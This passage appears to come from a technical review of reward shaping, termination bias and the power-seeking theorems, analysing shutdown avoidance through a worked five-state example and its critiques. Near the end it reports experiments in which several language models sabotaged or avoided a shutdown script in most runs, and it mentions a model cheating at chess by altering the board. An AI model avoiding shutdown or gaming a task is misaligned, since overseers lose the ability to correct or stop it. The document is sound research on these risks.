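| S pays 0, all else −1 | −10 | −1 |
| Add 2 everywhere but S | 10 | 1 |
| Add 2 everywhere, S included | 10 | 19 |

The second row reverses the agent's choice. In the third row shutting down is again better by 9, as it was in the first.

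An agent may seek an ending even when a positive reward is available elsewhere. Suppose we start from the example's original rewards, set the reward at S to 0, and subtract c from the reward at every other state. At γ = 0.9, crossing to R2 is worth 41.5 − 10c and shutting down is worth 1 − c, so the two tie at c = 4.5, where R2 still gives a reward of 0.5 per step. If c is slightly higher, R2's reward is still positive but too small to make up for the negative rewards on the way there, so shutting down is better.

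Müller and Kudenko connect this to potential-based shaping, since adding c to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), which is −20 when c = 2 and γ = 0.9. But in runs that end, such shaping is safe only if the terminal state has a potential of 0. If S has potential 0 and every other state −20, shaping adds 20 to the reward for moving from H to S. Of this, 2 is the ordinary addition at H and 18 is the discounted value of receiving 2 per step in S forever. So a designer who wants to shift the scale safely can either keep adding the constant after the ending or add its whole discounted value on entry to the terminal state. Müller and Kudenko note that an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts, by Sun and colleagues, left out the condition on the terminal state's potential.

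A non-zero potential at an ending can by itself reverse the agent's choice. In the second row of the table, suppose S has a potential of 20, every other state has 0, and the run stops when the agent reaches S. The agent gets a bonus of 18 for shutting down and never loses it, so shutting down is worth 19, compared with 10 for staying. If the run continued, the agent would lose 2 per step in S, and these losses would cancel the bonus. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves potentials at endings non-zero, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

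### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

The zero point can cause problems even when nobody sets the rewards by hand. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for moves that look like the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that common versions of this reward favour long or short runs regardless of what the expert did.

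Let D be the probability the classifier gives that a move is the expert's. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, and ending a run implicitly gives a reward of 0, so the agent gains by keeping the run going. The reward log D is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the run early. A third version, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the classifier easily distinguishes the agent's moves from the expert's, so the rewards are mostly negative and agents commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

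Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state example to show how the first version lets an agent gain reward by looping. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2, returns to state 1, and then follows the expert's route. The classifier gives almost no reward for the move back, which the expert never makes, but the agent twice collects the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2. With their figures and γ = 0.99, the detour earns about 37 per cent more than the expert's route. The expert's route earns more only if γ is below about 0.73.

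Another test used an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for every move, so the reward was always the same positive constant. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must stay upright, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the expert. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

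Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state. They add a marker to the state description that shows when a run is over, so the classifier can learn whether the expert tends to end up there. With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks. One could instead add the absorbing state's whole discounted value, γr/(1 − γ) for a learned reward r, to the last step, using the same calculation that gave 18 above. They found this much less stable in practice.

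### Time limits mistaken for endings

Training runs often stop after a fixed number of steps, just so that the agent can start again somewhere else. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common mistake of treating this cut-off as if the environment had ended the run, which makes the learner count any reward after the cut-off as 0.

In the five-state example, settling at W is better than crossing to R2 over a three-step run, but crossing is worth more at γ = 0.9 if the run continues. So if training runs stop after three steps, an agent that treats the cut-off as a true ending learns to settle at W.

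As a remedy, Pardo and colleagues propose that the learner add its own estimate of the last state's future value when time runs out, and add 0 only when the environment ends the run. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping. With it, an agent trained on Hopper in runs of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

Sometimes the deadline is part of the task. The agent then needs to know how much time is left, because the same position at a different time is a different state. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a state A, where waiting gives a reward of 0, and a trap B. Jumping to B gives 1, and every step there gives −1. The best policy is to jump at the last possible moment. If runs last more than one step, an agent that cannot tell how much time is left does best by never jumping. On Hopper, an agent that knew the deadline learned to throw itself forward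 just before time ran out, which gains distance but would be a poor policy for a robot meant to keep going.

Müller and Kudenko require the shaping potential to be 0 when a time limit cuts an episode off, as well as at a real ending. This is correct if the learner counts everything after the cut-off as 0, but not if it uses partial-episode bootstrapping. In that case, the learner's estimate for the last state already includes −Φ for that state, which should cancel the potential in the final shaping reward. Setting that potential to 0 leaves the −Φ uncancelled. A designer therefore needs to decide how the learner treats cut-offs before choosing their potentials.

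### Death as a state that pays zero

The same arithmetic appears in the theory of AIXI, a mathematical model of a general agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that a reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with reward 0, even though the model doesn't explicitly assign that reward.

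Whether the agent seeks or avoids death then depends on the sign of the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and something better than 0 is available. If all rewards are negative, it takes any action that leads to certain death. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] thus turns death from the worst outcome into the best. They suggest using this as a tripwire, so that an agent would terminate itself once it became capable of doing so, but concede that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

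An agent that has to learn about its environment also has the problem that it never observes its own death. Each time AIXI survives a risky step, it shifts belief from the risky environment to a safe one that would have produced the same observations. Along the path it follows, its estimated chance of death tends to zero, even if the real risk does not. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

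Hutter has since moderated the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, keep it as one option but know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They argue that it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. They then compute values with the Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as the death interpretation. Subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the worst continuation by 1 per step, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The reversal that Martin and colleagues found therefore depends on fixing the value of the missing future at 0.

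### A checklist for auditing a reward

Given a graph, a reward and the agent's discount factor, an auditor can check for these problems as follows.

1. Write every bonus and penalty on the arrow or state where the agent receives it. Find the best reachable cycle with and without each bonus, and compare the optimal policies at the agent's own γ.
2. Try to solve for a potential behind each bonus. If there is none, calculate how large the bonus can get before the optimal policy changes, as with the 4.2 for H to W.
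3. Write down what each absorbing state pays per step, including any zero that the software supplies by default. Add and subtract a constant everywhere else. If a modest shift changes whether the agent seeks an ending, the designer needs a reason for the zero point.
4. If the reward is learned, look at its possible range. A reward that can never be negative, or never positive, favours long or short runs before any training has taken place.
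5. For each way a run can stop, decide whether the environment or the training schedule stops it. Give the agent the remaining time if the deadline is real, and otherwise have the learner estimate what would have followed.
6. Set potentials to 0 at real endings, and treat cut-offs in the way that matches the learner.

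## Counting which moves most reward functions favour

An analyst may know the graph of an environment without knowing which reward an agent will pursue in it. Turner and colleagues developed a theory for this case, in which they hold the graph fixed, vary the reward, and compare how many reward functions favour each move. Their main finding is that, when the graph has certain symmetries, moves that keep more options open are optimal for at least as many reward functions as moves that keep fewer. An agent that shuts down has only one option left, so the theory has become a leading formal argument that agents with most goals would avoid shutdown.

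### Options as visit distributions

To list an agent's options without mentioning reward, Turner and colleagues look at how the agent can divide its time. The visit distribution of a policy π from a state s gives the discounted number of visits to each state x:

f(x) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is at x after t steps), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

In the five-state example, an agent that starts at H, crosses the back room and stays at R2 visits H with weight 1, R1 with weight γ and R2 with weight γ²/(1 − γ). These weights don't depend on the rewards. The return is the sum of each state's weight times its reward, which here is 1 + 5γ²/(1 − γ), as before.

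The example's 32 policies produce only seven visit distributions from H, one for each cycle in the graph, because policies that differ only in states the agent never visits produce the same distribution.

Two of these seven options are never uniquely best. The visit weights for shuttling between H and W are a weighted average of the weights for staying at H and for settling at W, so the return from shuttling always lies between the other two returns. The same holds for shuttling in the back room. Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if some reward function and discount factor make it strictly better than every other option, and dominated otherwise. The agent has five non-dominated options from H, one for each state where it can settle, and one from S.

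### POWER

One philosophical account describes power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number by averaging the optimal value of a state over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the best discounted return available from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

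Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The highest of n such draws is n/(n + 1) on average. As γ approaches 1, the agent can go to the best state it can reach and stay there, with no loss from the time spent getting there. As γ approaches 0, only the best state within one move matters.

| State | States within one move | POWER as γ → 0 | States reachable | POWER at γ = 1 |
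| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 4 | 4/5 | 5 | 5/6 |
| W | 2 | 2/3 | 5 | 5/6 |
| S | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| R1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| R2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 |

H and W differ in POWER for a shortsighted agent but not for a farsighted one. Turner and colleagues generalise this in Proposition 5.5, which shows that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. An agent at H can always go to W and then act as if it had started there, so it is never more than one step behind. With rewards between 0 and 1, H and W differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

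For a very farsighted agent, then, POWER is almost constant within a strongly connected component and falls only when the agent leaves one. In the example, it falls from 5/6 to 2/3 when the agent enters the back room and from 5/6 to 1/2 when it shuts down. In a deterministic graph at γ = 1, no move can raise POWER, because the agent could already reach every state that it can reach after the move. Turner and colleagues accordingly define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. In such a graph at γ = 1, an action that loses no POWER therefore seeks the most.

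### Orbits and votes

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards, as does the optimality probability of an action. If only S ever gives reward, POWER is higher at S than at R1. Any claim that S has "less power" therefore needs a way to compare distributions.

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with the others in its orbit, the set of all functions that result from permuting which state gets which reward. When a single state has reward 1 and the others have 0, the orbit has five members, one for each state. R1 has more POWER than S under two of them, where the reward is in R1 or R2, and less under one, where it is in S. The two states tie under the other two, so the count favours R1 by two to one.

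In this sense, an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy its reverse. Ties count, so "most" can mean only half of the members for which the two quantities differ. Orbits of distributions over reward functions are defined in the same way. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The inequality then simply holds for that distribution, as 2/3 > 1/2 does in the table.

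The proof that reward functions favouring S never outnumber those favouring R1 relies on swapping the two states' rewards. If S is worth more than R1 under some reward function, S must have the higher reward, because an agent at R1 can collect R1's reward forever by staying there. After the swap, an agent at R1 can collect that higher reward forever while S gives the lower one, so R1 is now worth more. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours S has its own match that favours R1. Some reward functions that favour R1 have no such match. For example, if only R2 gives a reward, R1 is worth more than S both before and after the swap.

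Turner and colleagues prove their general results with the same idea. They look for a way to swap pairs of states that turns one set of options into a copy of part of another. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of those states gives a function that favours the larger one.

This method counts each permutation of a reward function once, but Turner and colleagues note that some permutations may be more likely than others because designers try to specify good rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them.

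### Results for every discount factor

Turner and colleagues show in Proposition 6.6 that if the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, whatever the discount factor. They use a similar test in Proposition 6.9 to show that, of two actions at the same state, the one with more options tends to be optimal. This result also requires that the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking one of them.

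The choice at H between the back room and shutdown passes both tests. Swapping S with R1 turns "go to S and stay" into "go to R1 and stay", which is one of the options in the back room. The agent can visit W first, but it must return to H before entering R1 or S.

There are 120 ways to assign the example's rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 to the five states. The table shows how many of these assignments make each first move from H optimal, and how that number changes with γ.

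| γ | Stay at H | Go to W | Shut down | Enter the back room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 36 |
| 1/2 to 3/5 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 42 |
| Above 3/5 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 48 |

The assignments favouring shutdown never outnumber those favouring the back room, as the proposition requires, although the two tie at low γ. The counts change with γ only because of the 24 assignments that put the 5 at R2. Under these assignments, an agent with low γ crosses to R2 only if the reward at R1 is also high, while an agent with γ above 3/5 always crosses.

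The back room can offer more long-run options than shutdown and still fail the strict copy requirement. Suppose the agent could no longer stay at R1 and had to go on to R2, where it could stay or turn back. The back room would still have two long-run options (settling at R2 and shuttling), and shutdown would have one. But "go to S and stay" would no longer have a copy in the back room, because the agent could not reach any state there in one move and then stay.

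A one-step delay is enough to remove the guarantee, so more reward functions can now favour shutdown than entering the back room. Ten reward functions give 1 to three states and 0 to the other two. For any γ below 1, shutdown is optimal whenever S has reward 1, which is true of six of the ten. Entering the back room is optimal only if R1 and R2 both have reward 1, which is true of three. One function makes both moves optimal, so five favour only shutdown and two favour only the back room.

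Turner and colleagues acknowledge that environments rarely have symmetries this exact, but they suggest that Proposition 6.9 would apply to a robot moving through a room with a vase, where breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options.

### Results for average reward

Since delays don't affect average reward, Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, the long-run shares of time spent in each state. By Theorem 6.13, if one set of recurrent state distributions contains a copy of another, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. The theorem requires that the remaining non-dominated distributions share no states with either set. Proposition 6.12 is the corresponding result for POWER at γ = 1.

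In the altered graph, where the agent can't stay at R1, settling at R2 is a copy of settling at S. The theorem therefore implies that shutdown can't be favoured by more reward functions than entering the back room. Of the same ten reward functions, entering the back room is now average-optimal for the six that give R2 a reward of 1. Shutdown is also average-optimal for six. Three functions make both optimal, which leaves a tie, with three favouring only the back room and three favouring only shutdown.

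The original graph is simpler because the agent can stay in any of the five states. With distinct rewards, the average-optimal agent settles in the state with the highest reward, and each state has the highest reward in 24 of the 120 permutations. The agent therefore ends up in S for a fifth of the permutations and in one of the other four states for the rest.

Corollary 6.14 generalises this count. Average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given one-cycle, provided that the agent can reach another. The corollary applies to W and R2 as much as to S, since an agent settles at each of them in only 24 of 120 cases. Shutdown differs in that the agent cannot pass through it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the middle of a room. Under most reward functions, it will not idle there forever, but it may well cross that spot on the way to somewhere else. An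 agent that enters a terminal state can't go on to any other one-cycle, so to end up elsewhere, it must avoid the terminal state completely.

The theorem also gives no advantage to reversible regions as such. The pair H and W is an exact copy of the pair R1 and R2, and each pair contains the highest-reward state in 48 permutations. An average-optimal agent is therefore as likely to lock itself into the back room as to stay where it can still go anywhere.

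Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player avoids ghosts in a maze. They keep the game's dynamics but ignore its score. In the position they examine, going left means immediate death, which leads to a "game over" state showing the final arrangement of the board. Going elsewhere lets the player reach thousands of other recurrent state distributions, none of which can be reached after going left. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal not to go left. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, describe the player as surviving in order to reach some later terminal state, so the result concerns immediate death and doesn't show that most reward functions favour staying alive forever.

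Larger environments often have the required symmetry because they contain repeated structures. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its recurrent state distributions fall into three similar sets, one for each room.

### Where an agent ends up and how it gets there

The theorem for average reward describes destinations, and Turner and colleagues warn that it doesn't say which actions an agent takes to reach them. In the five-state example, staying at H for one step or visiting W is compatible with the best average reward in all 120 cases, since the agent can still go anywhere afterwards. Entering R1 is compatible with it in two-fifths of cases and shutting down in one-fifth. (This lets the agent act differently when it is next at H. Turner and colleagues consider fixed policies, under which an agent that stays at H once stays there forever, so staying is average-optimal in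 only a fifth of cases.)

A discounting agent loses value by waiting, so it heads directly for its destination. For the rewards in the table above and any γ above 3/5, the most common optimal first move is to enter the back room. That move permanently reduces POWER at γ = 1 from 5/6 to 2/3, while going to W would keep it at 5/6. Including the 24 cases of shutdown, the agent's first move is irreversible in 72 of the 120 cases. Most reward functions in this orbit thus favour giving up options permanently, even though shutdown is rare. The theorems compare one set of options with another and don't imply that most agents keep as many options open as they can.

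Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this point with a small environment. One action leads to a state from which an agent can reach three long-run outcomes, and another leads to a state from which it can reach only two of them. With uniform rewards, POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4 after the first action and 2/3 after the second. Yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a longer route for an agent whose best outcome is one of those two.

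They are more confident about forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. At a fork, the action that leads to more outcomes tends to be both average-optimal and POWER-seeking. They think forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. The choice between the back room and shutdown is an example.

POWER can also overstate what a real agent can do, because it assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward. Turner and colleagues describe a state with a huge number of actions, where one action leads to a first terminal state, one leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will practically never find the first two. A neighbouring state with two easily found outcomes offers that agent more control, even though its POWER is lower. Turner and colleagues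 therefore define a version of POWER that averages over the policies an agent would actually produce for each reward.

The theorems assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully. Irregular randomness can break the exact similarity between sets of options. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic settings, but do not claim to have shown this. They also conjecture that farsighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

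### Beyond optimal policies

Turner and Tadepalli found that the swap argument works for any decision procedure with a parameter that can be rearranged to redirect the choice, even if the procedure isn't optimal and the setting isn't a Markov decision process. They call a procedure retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B.

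Using several permutations can strengthen the bound. Suppose n permutations each redirect the choice from A to B, keep settings within the allowed range, and never produce the same setting as one another. Then at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. In a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes (death, a cherry and an apple), we can swap the utility of death with that of either fruit, so at least twice as many utility functions favour survival as favour death. In the five-state example, swapping S's reward with each of the other four gives a ratio of at least four to one for average reward, which matches the count of 96 to 24.

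An agent is retargetable if it picks the outcome with the highest utility, or if it picks the one with the lowest. An agent that chooses an outcome at random meets the definition trivially, because it is always more likely to land in the larger set. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so retargetability implies nothing about what it tends to do.

Whether rewards attach to actions or to future states can reverse which moves most reward functions favour. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins with five available actions. If rewards attach to actions, the number of reward functions for which a greedy agent chooses something other than "down" is at least four times the number for which it chooses "down". If "down" were the only action that kept the player alive, an agent with rewards on actions would usually die, while one with rewards on future states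 would usually go down and survive.

The agent must also be capable enough to act on a changed reward. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of this game. Changing the rewards for items in other rooms could not affect what it learned, so it was not retargetable towards those rooms. Go-Explore, which explores far more thoroughly, could learn to collect whichever items gave the most reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable and so produce stronger tendencies to keep options open. They add that their results don't apply to a system that cannot be retargeted, and are no cause for concern if the system is aligned with human interests.

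*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) extends the permutation argument to decision trees, where the agent may assign any utility to final outcomes instead of adding up rewards over time. Tarsney calls an agent random if its utilities come from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. If one branch offers every lottery over outcomes that another offers, and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the branch with more lotteries. Survival usually has this advantage over destruction, since a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result.

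The conclusion weakens when one branch contains only a relabelled copy of the other. The random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger branch, but not necessarily more likely. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Both lotteries available by going down beat the one from going up exactly when the second outcome is better than the first, so the extra option makes no difference and the agent is equally likely to go up or down.

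Tarsney also proves that no notion of power that predicts choices in this way can rank every pair of options. Many real choices would therefore be unpredictable without some knowledge of the agent's goals. The prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Trained agents

Training shapes the goals that an agent acquires, so a count over all possible reward functions may be a poor guide to trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only training-compatible goals, which are the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in every training state is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training, and agents tested with the coin elsewhere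 ran past it to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or continue but can't return to any state seen in training. The training data don't limit the rewards in this new region, so permuting those rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown suboptimal. With n such revisitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

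In their model the shutdown state gives reward only once, whereas a terminal state in Turner and colleagues' theory gives reward at every later step. A state therefore counts towards n if its expected discounted number of visits exceeds 1. If H is the new state and the whole five-state example is outside the training data, then H, W and R1 qualify at any positive γ, and R2 qualifies when γ/(1 − γ) > 1, or γ > 1/2. The bound is then 3/4 for 0 < γ ≤ 1/2 and 4/5 for γ > 1/2.

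The actual share can be much larger. With the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 and γ = 0.9, shutdown is optimal for 24 of the 120 permutations if the agent keeps receiving S's reward at every step, and for none if it receives that reward only once. The proof also requires that no reward is negative, because negative rewards can make an agent seek an ending.

Krakovna and Kramar turn this share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects this assumption because trained systems generalise from similar situations. Krakovna and Kramar call the assumption a simplification, along with their assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that it cannot return from the new situation to familiar ones.

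In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that training with rewards does not generally produce a system that seeks reward. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards behaviour that earned more reward. Applying the theorem about optimal policies to these systems therefore requires separate evidence about what goals they have learned.

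### Tests from 2025 and 2026

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), it is still an open question whether frontier AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Researchers can measure POWER directly in small grid environments, for example with POWERplay, a set of tools Harris released in 2022. Nobody can list a language model's states and options in the same way, so experiments on these models measure behaviour instead. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) lists behaviours such as refusing to shut down, sabotaging a shutdown command and cheating at chess by altering the board.

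Thorstad describes a large experiment of this kind by Schlatter and colleagues, published in 2026. They gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. All the models in the original test had an unfinished task, which gave them a reason to continue. The experiment therefore shows how models handle a conflict between shutdown and one particular task, not how many goals would favour avoiding shutdown.

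Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. They gave an open language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the same 76 prompts at each of 16 stages of its training. The prompts covered topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. The last phase of training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems in subjects such as maths and coding. Another model judged whether each answer expressed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

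| Stage of training | Share of answers flagged |
| --- | --- |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning, then fell to less than half of what it had been after supervised fine-tuning. Of the 76 prompts, 13 drew a flagged answer only from the supervised fine-tuned model and 3 only from the final model. In a larger version of the model, tested only at those two stages, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. Alparslan and colleagues also found that harmful-sounding wording did not explain the pattern.

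The peak is less certain than the overall fall. A second judge agreed with the first on 88 per cent of answers from the final model but on only 55 per cent at step 200. The prompts also measure what the model writes, which may differ from any goal it has. Even with perfect measurement, the theorems would not predict this curve. They compare optimal behaviour across many rewards, while this model trained on one kind of reward and could rarely gain anything in training by staying in operation.

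## Testing whether shutdown avoidance needs a shutdown state with no exit

In the five-state example, an agent that maximises average reward avoids entering S for four-fifths of the 120 ways of assigning the rewards. This could be because S has no exit or because S is only one state. An analyst can separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time and recomputing the fraction. Each change is to the world itself, so adding an arrow from S to H, for example, means that the machine really can start again.

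### Adding a way back from S to H

With the new arrow, S still has the highest reward in 24 of the 120 permutations, so the agent still settles there in a fifth of cases. But visiting S no longer lowers the agent's average reward, because it can return to H and go on to whichever state is best. Entering S is now average-optimal in all 120 cases, up from 24. (Like the earlier count for W, this count allows the agent to choose differently the next time it is at H.) The POWER of S at γ = 1 rises from 1/2 to 5/6, the same as H and W. The incentive to avoid entering S came entirely from the missing exit. The only tendency left is the general one not to stay in any given state forever.

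For γ below 1, the arrow doesn't change which first move from H is optimal under any reward function. Like shuttling between H and W, shuttling between H and S is never uniquely best. With γ above 3/5, going to S is still optimal for only 24 of the 120 assignments. The arrow does change how much the agent loses by going to S. These are the losses with the example's own rewards, for which the best plan is to cross to R2.

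| γ | Loss from entering S, no exit | Loss from entering S, with return arrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 292 | 6.8 |
| 0.999 | 2,992 | 7.0 |

The detour delays the agent's arrival at R2 by two steps. The agent misses two rewards of 5 and collects an extra 2 and 1, so it never loses more than 7. An optimal agent would therefore give up at most 7 in reward to stay out of S, whereas without the exit that amount grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Proposition 5.5 similarly shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of H and S now differs by at most 1 − γ. Counting only optimal first moves at γ = 0.99 would show no effect from the new arrow.

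An agent that can wake itself at any time has hardly been shut down, so it matters who controls the exit. Suppose instead that an operator restarts the machine with probability 0.001 per step, which is another case of a slow escape. As γ approaches 1, the loss from entering S approaches 3,004, because the agent spends an average of 1,000 steps receiving a reward of 2 instead of 5 and then an extra step at H. At γ = 0.99 the loss is 266, close to the 292 for a state with no exit.

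We can also make the opposite change and delete the arrow from W to H. Entering W is then average-optimal in only 24 of 120 cases, and the POWER of W at γ = 1 falls from 5/6 to 1/2. These are the original figures for S, even though the machine is running and doing its job at W, so the calculation doesn't depend on S being "off".

### Ten sleep states and the Dreamland Problem

If we remove the return arrow and replace S with ten sleep states, the agent can stay in any of them or move between any two, but it can never leave the group. The graph now has 14 states, and each has the highest reward in an equal share of permutations. Entering the sleep region is as irreversible as before, but it is now average-optimal for 10/14 of the permutations, or about 71 per cent. Five sleep states would have been enough for a majority. POWER at γ = 1 is 10/11 in the sleep region, compared with 14/15 at H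 and 2/3 in the back room.

Thorstad uses this idea against the power-seeking theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He starts with an environment from Turner and colleagues' paper, in which an agent can enter a left or right room or shut down, and can't reverse the choice. The right room offers more options than the left, and both offer more than shutdown, so the theorems rank them in that order for most reward functions. In the Dreamland Problem, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network in which every state leads to every other in one step and none leads out.

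If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. Proposition 6.9 then implies that, at every discount factor, entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many reward functions as entering either room. Thorstad suggests letting each Dreamland state represent a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, so that most agents that won't shut down could still be induced to run one of these processes.

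Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems have two ways to respond, and both create problems for them. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the threat isn't durable, because developers could remove it by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If a large network of similar states deserves no more weight than a single shutdown state, we can't infer much about how likely agents are to avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

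Under the second response, the ten sleep states must all have the same reward, so there are again only five rewards to permute, and entering the region is average-optimal for a fifth of the permutations. The share is therefore 20 or 71 per cent depending on whether the agent's goals distinguish one kind of sleep from another, which the graph alone doesn't determine.

Turner and colleagues' best reply is to accept the first horn of the dilemma as a mathematical result. They claim only that certain symmetries are sufficient for a tendency, and in the Dreamland Problem those symmetries favour Dreamland. The problem therefore does not refute their theorems, but the theorems support a claim about shutdown avoidance only for environments where the agent has more long-run options if it stays on.

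Dreamland is also a weaker safety measure than the first horn suggests, because designers don't draw rewards at random. Suppose each of the ten sleep states gives a reward of 2 per step, as S did, and the other rewards are unchanged. At γ = 0.9 the agent still crosses to R2. Adding sleep states changes the count over reward functions without changing what this agent does. A count therefore can't establish that a particular agent would enter Dreamland or, in the case of the original theorem, that it would avoid S.

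### Do permuted rewards say anything about a given agent?

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He calls this the motivational inertness of involution, where an involution is a swap of the kind used in the proofs. For example, an agent in the two-room environment that assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to anything else will shut down, even if most permutations of its values favour something else.

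The natural argument for the permutations' relevance is that the agent was lucky. Slightly different training could have given it one of the other value functions, so many agents trained in similar ways will avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that this doesn't follow if training steers agents away from those values. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her isn't just lucky to have that preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions produces many more permutations that favour crime, but it hardly makes that person more likely to commit a crime.

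Turner and colleagues partly concede this when they note that designers try to specify good rewards, but they add that rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking may still be hard to find. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, discusses this as "designer neutrality" and objects that the difficulty has to be argued for. The theorems can't provide that argument because they don't model designers.

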